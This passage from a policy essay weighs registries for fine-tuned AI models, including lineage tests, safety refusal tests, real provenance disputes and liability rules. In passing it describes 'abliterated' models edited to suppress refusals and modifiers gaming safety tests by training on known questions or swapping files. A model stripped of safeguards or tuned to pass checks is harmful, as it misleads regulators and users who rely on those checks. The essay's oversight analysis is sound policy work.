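If Lin kept her weights private, a registry could still query her model. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) give two models the same inputs and measure how similar their outputs are. They compare the result with the similarity between models known to be unrelated. If Lin's model resembles its supposed base model much more than unrelated models do, it's probably a derivative.

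The method was tested on more than 600 models. Between 90% and 95% of the models it identified as derivatives really were, and it found 80% to 90% of all the derivatives. The largest model tested had 4 billion parameters, while several of the models trending on Hugging Face in October 2026 had more than 100 billion, so the accuracy might differ for models that large.

Derivatives the test misses could be a bigger problem for a registry than false matches. Suppose 1,000 people file entries, and 950 name their base model truthfully. If the test recognises 85% of genuine derivatives, it will fail to confirm about 143 truthful entries, nearly three times the 50 false ones. A registry should treat a failed match as a reason to ask for more evidence rather than as grounds for refusal.

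The share of matches that are correct depends on the mix of related and unrelated pairs the researchers test, so it isn't the same as a false-positive rate. Suppose they tested 100 related and 100 unrelated pairs, found 85 of the related ones, and 92.5% of their matches were correct. They would also have matched about seven unrelated pairs, a false-positive rate of about 7%.

That may be tolerable if a registry compares Lin's model only with the one she named. If she named none and the office tried 1,000 candidates, about 70 unrelated models would appear to match. Even the weight test, with its cut-off of 0.001, would produce about 3,200 false matches if someone could run it against every model on Hugging Face. The office could use a stricter cut-off, but a declared base model makes the search much easier.

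Neither test shows by itself which model came first. If two companies fine-tune the same base model, their versions will resemble each other even if neither copied the other. Dated entries would help, because a model whose hash was filed in March can't be a copy of one that didn't exist until June.

Extensive retraining and deliberate disguise can make both tests less reliable. Distillation may leave no trace in the weights. A distilled model's outputs may still resemble the original's, but the resemblance wouldn't prove how the modifier made the model.

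### The dispute over Pangu and Qwen

At the end of June 2025, the Chinese technology company Huawei published Pangu Pro MoE, a model with 72 billion parameters. Within days, an anonymous group called HonestAGI posted an analysis on the code-sharing site GitHub, arguing that Huawei had derived the model from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B instead of training it from scratch.

HonestAGI took the weights that determine how a model relates words to one another and calculated how widely they varied in each layer. The correlation between the two models' results was 0.927, where 1 would be a perfect match.

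Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, which developed Pangu, denied building the model by further training another company's model. It said it had designed the architecture itself and trained the model on Huawei's Ascend chips. The lab acknowledged using some open-source code and said it had followed the licences. Someone claiming to work on Pangu then alleged online that the team had reused other companies' models, but outsiders couldn't verify who had written the post. Alibaba did not immediately comment when Reuters asked about the dispute.

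Anyone with enough computing equipment could download both models and repeat HonestAGI's calculation. Interpreting the resulting score of 0.927 was much harder. Two models with similar designs and training methods might develop similar patterns without sharing any weights. HonestAGI gave no exact error rate, so a reader couldn't tell how often unrelated models would score as high.

Huawei's use of another company's code didn't show whether it had also reused that company's weights, because code can be reused without the weights. The best evidence would have been Huawei's training records and the versions of the model it saved during training, which outsiders didn't have.

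A registry could make such a dispute easier to resolve by asking anyone who claims to have trained a model from scratch to file hashes of several saved versions. The hashes would reveal nothing about the weights. If someone later challenged the claim, the developer could give the saved versions to an independent expert, who could confirm that they matched the hashes and check whether the model had developed gradually from random weights.

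### What a short safety test would add

A lineage test can confirm which model Lin started with, but not whether her fine-tuning made it less safe. A registry could give every modified language model the same short test, with perhaps 500 dangerous requests it should refuse and 100 harmless ones it should answer. Without the harmless requests, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

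The base model should be tested too, so that nobody blames Lin for faults it had before she modified it. In her entry, the two models' scores differ by only five refusals, which could be due to chance. If her model had refused only 200 requests, that would almost certainly mean the fine-tuning had damaged its safeguards.

Software could run and score most of the test. If each test cost $2 in computing time (an invented figure), testing every model added to Hugging Face in 2025 would have cost about $2.3 million. The test would be most useful to modifiers like Lin, who could unknowingly weaken a model's safeguards by training it on harmless data.

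A check would add less when people advertise their modifications. Four of the 30 trending models that Hugging Face listed in late October 2026 had "uncensored" or "abliterated" in their names. "Abliterated" usually means that someone has edited the weights to suppress refusals. Two of the four had more than 1.7 million downloads each. A registry could find models like these by searching model names for those words.

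A short test can miss rare failures. If a model gives a dangerous answer to one request in 1,000, a test with 500 requests has about a 39% chance of catching it. The model could also fail only in a language the test doesn't use, or only when a request contains a particular phrase.

Other harms have little to do with whether a model refuses dangerous requests. The model that Betley's team fine-tuned on insecure code gave malicious advice when asked ordinary questions. An adapter for making fake images of one woman would need a different test, and even a standard set of image requests wouldn't include her name.

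Modifiers who knew the registry's test questions could train their models to pass, so the registry would have to keep some questions secret and replace them regularly. A modifier could also submit one file for testing and publish another. To catch this, the registry could record the hash of the file it tested, and the hosting site could compare it with the hash of the published file.

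## Who would file, who would object and who would answer for a false entry

Tests of lineage and safety can catch problems only in models that somebody has filed. Sato files to get a right, but if a law made Lin register her fine-tuned tutoring model, she would spend an hour on a form, draw officials' attention to her company and get nothing in return. A utility-model office therefore has to worry about too many weak entries, while an AI registry would have more trouble with missing, vague or anonymous ones.

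### Why people would stay out

Even supporters of AI registries expect some evasion. McKernon and colleagues acknowledge that developers have good reasons to avoid registering, since filing takes time and could lead to further regulation. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) argues that some people who modify models couldn't afford to comply with rules, and others would bet that the rules wouldn't be enforced against them.

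New York City has a comparable duty, but it relies on public notices instead of a registry. Its Local Law 144 applies to employers who use software to help choose whom to hire or promote. According to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, they must have the software independently audited for bias every year, publish the results and tell candidates about the software. Employers who break the law face civil penalties.

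A Cornell University study found that few companies disclosed anything, according to PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*. The law covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human decisions, and some employers said theirs fell outside that definition. The city relied on complaints to enforce the law, but applicants who don't know that software rejected them have no reason to complain about it. At the time of the study, the city had received no complaints.

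The lack of complaints didn't mean employers were complying. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that state auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, where the city's agency had found one. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the auditors called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the agency's reviews. Thirty-two companies are too few to show how common violations are across the city, but the findings suggest that more complaints wouldn't have solved the problem, because the agency also had trouble recognising violations.

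An honest entry can also expose the person who files it to liability. Hacker and Holweg explain that under the EU's revised product liability rules, which member states have until December 2026 to adopt, anyone who substantially modifies a product and puts it on the market counts as its manufacturer. Suppose Lin writes in her entry that she changed how the model responds to upset pupils, and a pupil later comes to harm. The family's lawyer could use the entry as evidence that her change was substantial. An entry that read "Fine-tuned on school data" would be much weaker evidence, so even a careful firm would have a reason to write vaguely.

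### When an entry is worth having

An AI registry would attract empty entries if an entry brought some benefit, as China's utility-model register did when people could collect subsidies for filing. If a government paid for each registered model, Lin could file every weekly version of her model separately. If a city bought only registered models, companies would register half-finished products in case a contract came up.

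Legal protection could have the same effect. In *Agents, Inc*, Werbach (2026) proposes a registry for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. Basic registration gives an agent an identifier. Standard registration adds legal protections, to encourage people to file voluntarily. Full registration requires a surety bond, a third party's promise to pay if the filer doesn't meet its obligations. Standard registration would probably attract the most empty entries, because it offers protection without a bond. If a bond cost $1,000 a year (an invented figure), a business could easily afford one for an agent it used, but bonds for 1,000 idle registrations would cost $1 million a year.

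An entry can also be valuable because it looks like official approval. McKernon and colleagues want registered developers to have a logo or stamp to show customers, although their registry wouldn't require any particular safety test. A parent who saw the stamp on Lin's app could reasonably assume an official had tested it. The companies with the worst models would gain most from that misunderstanding, so the stamp would need to carry a plain statement that nobody had tested the model.

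### Who would gain from an objection

Mori challenges Sato's registration because it keeps his clips out of the shops. Competitors may also object to a claim about an AI model if the claim helps someone win public money, as happened in South Korea in January 2026. Five teams were taking part in a government programme to build AI models from scratch, and one was about to be eliminated, according to Digital Today. On 1 January the head of another startup, Sionic AI, alleged that Upstage's team had derived its model from one by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. He had found 96.8% similarity in parts of one small group of weights.

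Upstage held a public session in Seoul the next day and disclosed its training record, according to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*. KoreaTechDesk reports that the science ministry also confirmed an extra round of verification. Yoo (2026) recounts in *South Korea's AI-model plagiarism spat ends fast, leaving hard questions* that the dispute ended within a week, with a public apology and a technical verification. Outsiders never had such records in the dispute over Huawei's Pangu model. Upstage had a strong reason to disclose its records because it could have lost its place in the programme.

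Lin's tutoring model would attract much less attention. A rival might expose a false safety score to win her customers, but a false score doesn't stop it from selling its own app.

The developer of Lin's base model has a better reason to object if somebody blames the developer for an accident. Hacker and Holweg propose deciding who is liable by testing whether the base model has the same fault, so the developer would want the registry to show what Lin changed. Before an accident, the developer has little reason to check the registry, and Alibaba could hardly read the entries for more than 150,000 derivatives of Qwen. If a notorious model were derived from its own, a developer might even welcome a false entry that named someone else's base model.

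Hosting platforms are well placed to check entries because they have the files and can remove them, but they also want people to keep uploading. Hacker and Holweg would give hosting platforms duties like those of social media platforms in the EU, such as publishing transparency reports and letting people flag harm.

Hacker and Holweg also point to a 2013 judgment in which Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that Google had to act once it knew of defamatory suggestions from its search autocomplete. They expect courts to treat people who modify AI models or make them publicly accessible in the same way. If they're right, an objection in a registry could serve as the notice that obliges a modifier or a platform to act.

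Researchers can find false entries that nobody else has the skill to detect. But they can publish a paper about a new kind of falsehood, and probably not about another example of a known kind. A registry could pay for confirmed corrections, which would give people a reason to check routine entries too.

That leaves the registry's own staff, who could check a random sample to estimate how many entries are false, which they couldn't do by counting complaints. If they examined 400 entries and found 20 false ones, they could estimate that between 3% and 7% of all entries were false.

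### Proposals for the largest models

The best-known registry proposals concern a small number of very capable models. In *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) proposed a registration threshold slightly above GPT-4. Developers would confidentially describe a model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities. Nobody could lawfully deploy or use an unregistered model. Hadfield and her colleagues expected the registry to separate developers who follow a simple rule from those who evade it and deserve closer scrutiny.

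Missing entries are most useful to officials when there are few developers. If 19 out of 20 file, officials know which one to call. Suppose instead that there are 100,000 modifiers, that 100 of them mean harm and don't file, and that 30% of the rest don't bother to file. About 30,000 entries would be missing, and only about one in 300 of those would belong to someone who meant harm.

McKernon and colleagues, including Hadfield, would rely mainly on customers for enforcement. A company that used a qualifying model would have to check on a public portal whether the developer had registered it, and would face a fine for using an unregistered one. The check is quick but shows only whether an entry exists. McKernon and colleagues don't think prosecuting ordinary members of the public would be worthwhile, so people who download free models for themselves would probably go unpunished.

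They would also fine developers either a percentage of annual turnover or a fixed amount per day. At 2% of turnover (an illustrative rate), a company with sales of $10 billion would pay $200 million, Lin might pay $12,000, and a hobbyist with no sales would pay nothing. A registry of modified models would therefore need the daily fine for hobbyists, and someone would have to identify them before they could be fined.

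One of their rules for grouping models would suit modifiers better. A developer could group several versions into one "family" and file a full entry only for the most capable. A new version would need its own full entry only if it exceeded that one by a set margin, such as 20% more training compute. To discourage developers from putting everything into one family, any stricter requirement that one version triggered would apply to all of them. The 20% margin would miss small changes that remove a model's safeguards. But a modifier could still file 52 weekly versions as one entry, on the condition that a complaint about any of them would put them all under review.

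Hadfield (2026) presents the newest version of the proposal in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*. She still asks only for disclosure and would have commercial buyers verify registration, much as employers check that a new worker has permission to work. Software might repeat the check every time a customer's program called the model. If the registry suspended an entry, these checks would stop companies from using the model.

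The off-switch wouldn't work on published weights that someone runs offline. Hadfield leaves open whether a business that downloads an open model for internal work should have to check the registry.

### Proposals that reach modifiers

Many people who modify models publish them under a pseudonym, which would make a false entry hard to punish. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) propose a possible answer for AI agents. A private registry would give each agent an identifier and record the person or company responsible for it. Other people would see only the identifier, as with a car's number plate, but could ask the registry to trace that person or company if the agent caused harm. The system would also have to follow agents that people copy, split or merge, which is the same problem as recording a modified model's lineage. Participation would be voluntary at first, so someone planning to do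 harm could stay out.

Hacker and Holweg use liability to encourage filing. Suppose Lin's model gives a pupil dangerous instructions for a chemistry experiment, and the pupil is hurt. An expert puts the same question to Lin's model and the base model 1,000 times each. If Lin's model gives the instructions 40 times and the base model never does, Lin is liable. If both give them about 40 times, the base model's developer is liable. If the base model gives them 10 times and Lin's model gives them 40 times, both Lin and the developer may be liable, and the pupil could claim full damages from either.

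The expert needs an unaltered copy of the base model for this test, so Hacker and Holweg propose a voluntary repository where developers would deposit one. If a developer hadn't deposited a copy, a court could presume that the base model was defective or, under ordinary negligence law, that the developer was at fault. The developer could rebut the presumption with reliable documentation or by confidentially showing its evidence to a neutral expert. Hacker and Holweg doubt that courts would infer such a presumption from a voluntary scheme, so a legislature would have to create it.

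Like a utility model, the presumption gives developers something in return for filing. It would help most with models that customers can use only online, since the developer may replace or withdraw a version before anyone tests it, whereas many people already have copies of a popular open model. But a developer could deposit a safer version than the one it sold. Comparing file hashes would expose the switch if the model were open, but nobody outside the company has an online model's original file to compare with the deposit.

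Hacker and Holweg propose a separate voluntary registry that would record the main features of modifiers' models. They hope that taking part would signal responsible practice, but they attach no legal consequence to staying out. A legislature could extend their idea by having courts presume that the modification caused the harm if the modifier had filed no entry or a false one. Lin would then have a reason to file accurately, which might outweigh her reason to be vague. If neither she nor the base model's developer had filed, the court could presume that both were responsible and let them argue over their shares.

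Williams and colleagues would begin with voluntary guidance and with rules requiring the original developers to consider how others might modify their models. They would make modifiers register only if modified models still caused enough harm. The duty would then apply only to someone who had changed a regulated model and either knowingly altered its safeguards in a significant way or had other reasons to think the risk might be unacceptable. That person would have to register the change and its purpose, and show that the risk was acceptable or under control.

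Someone who removes safeguards to do harm is unlikely to register the modified model. A duty to register could still be useful, because a prosecutor might find it easier to prove that a person knowingly removed safeguards without registering than to prove what they planned to do with the model. The duty would not cover modifiers like Lin if they weakened a model's safeguards by accident and had no reason to suspect it.

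| Proposal | Who would file | Who would answer for a false entry | Penalty for a false entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield and colleagues, 2023 | Developers of the largest models | The developer | Substantial penalties, including at least de-registration |
| McKernon and colleagues, 2024 | Developers of the largest models | The developer, which must be a legal entity | Presumably the general fine for breaking registry rules |
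| Hadfield, 2026 | Developers of the largest models | The developer | Penalties for fraud or incomplete disclosure |
| Hadfield and colleagues, 2026 | People and companies that use AI agents | Presumably the person or company behind the agent | None specified |
| Hacker and Holweg | Base-model developers and modifiers, voluntarily | Not specified | None specified |
| Williams and colleagues | Modifiers who knowingly create serious risks | Presumably the modifier | None specified |

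The proposals that specify penalties cover large companies, which officials can find and which can afford to pay, while those that would cover modifiers don't specify a penalty. Corporate structure could also make it harder to hold a company responsible. Williams and colleagues warn that a developer could set up a subsidiary to fine-tune its model on data that the parent company may not use. They suggest holding whoever has economic control responsible, and the same rule could stop a company from filing false entries through a subsidiary with no money.

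### Which utility-model safeguards would carry over

Japan requires owners to obtain a technical opinion before enforcing a right. A similar rule would work whenever a modifier wanted to use an entry to get something. Lin could register after a formality check, but she would need an evaluation report before citing her entry in a bid for a school contract. A tester would compare her weights with the base model's and repeat her safety test. If 300 out of 10,000 modifiers needed reports at $5,000 each, the reports would cost $1.5 million, compared with $50 million for examining every model. People who give their models away would never need a report, so the registry would have to examine some of those models on its own initiative.

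Liability for misuse would also carry over from utility-model systems. Suppose a school chose Lin's model because her entry reported 485 refusals out of 500, but she had tested the wrong file. Under a rule like Japan's, she would have to pay for the harm unless she could show she had been careful. Under a rule like China's, the school would have to show she had acted in bad faith, which would be hard because Lin has the test records. The rule should also protect people who never read the entry, such as an injured pupil, because an entry that named the wrong base model could delay the discovery of what went wrong.

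Deleting a false entry from a registry of modified AI models would penalize only people who need an entry to do business. Sato loses a legal right she wanted when the German patent office cancels her utility model, but a hobbyist who registers only because he has to would be rid of an unwanted record. Deleting his entry would also hide the falsehood from everyone else. For modifiers who don't need an entry for business, the registry should correct the entry, keep the old version visible and fine the person who filed it.

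Germany's cheap and open challenge procedure would also need changes. A parent who noticed a false safety score would probably not pay 300 euros to correct it, so objections to an AI entry should be free, perhaps with a charge for companies that repeatedly file groundless objections against competitors. If Lin ignored an objection, the registry could mark her entry as disputed and test the model instead of cancelling the entry.

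Renewal fees would do more harm than good. They clear out utility models that their owners no longer find worth the fee, but a modifier would be glad to stop paying and let the entry lapse. McKernon and colleagues propose twice-yearly confirmations, which would come to about 2.3 million a year for the models added to Hugging Face in 2025 alone, many of them for models their makers had forgotten. One free email a year would be more realistic. If nobody replied, the registry could mark the entry as unconfirmed, which would also warn users that the model might be unmaintained.

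A utility model expires so that everyone can eventually use the invention. An entry in an AI registry doesn't stop anyone from using anything, so the public would gain little from its expiry. Lin's duty to update her entry could end when she withdraws the model, but the entry should remain because other people may still be running copies. Hacker and Holweg note that a substantial modification restarts the time limit for product liability claims in the EU. A registry that deleted entries after three years, the initial term of a German utility model, could destroy evidence that a court still needed.
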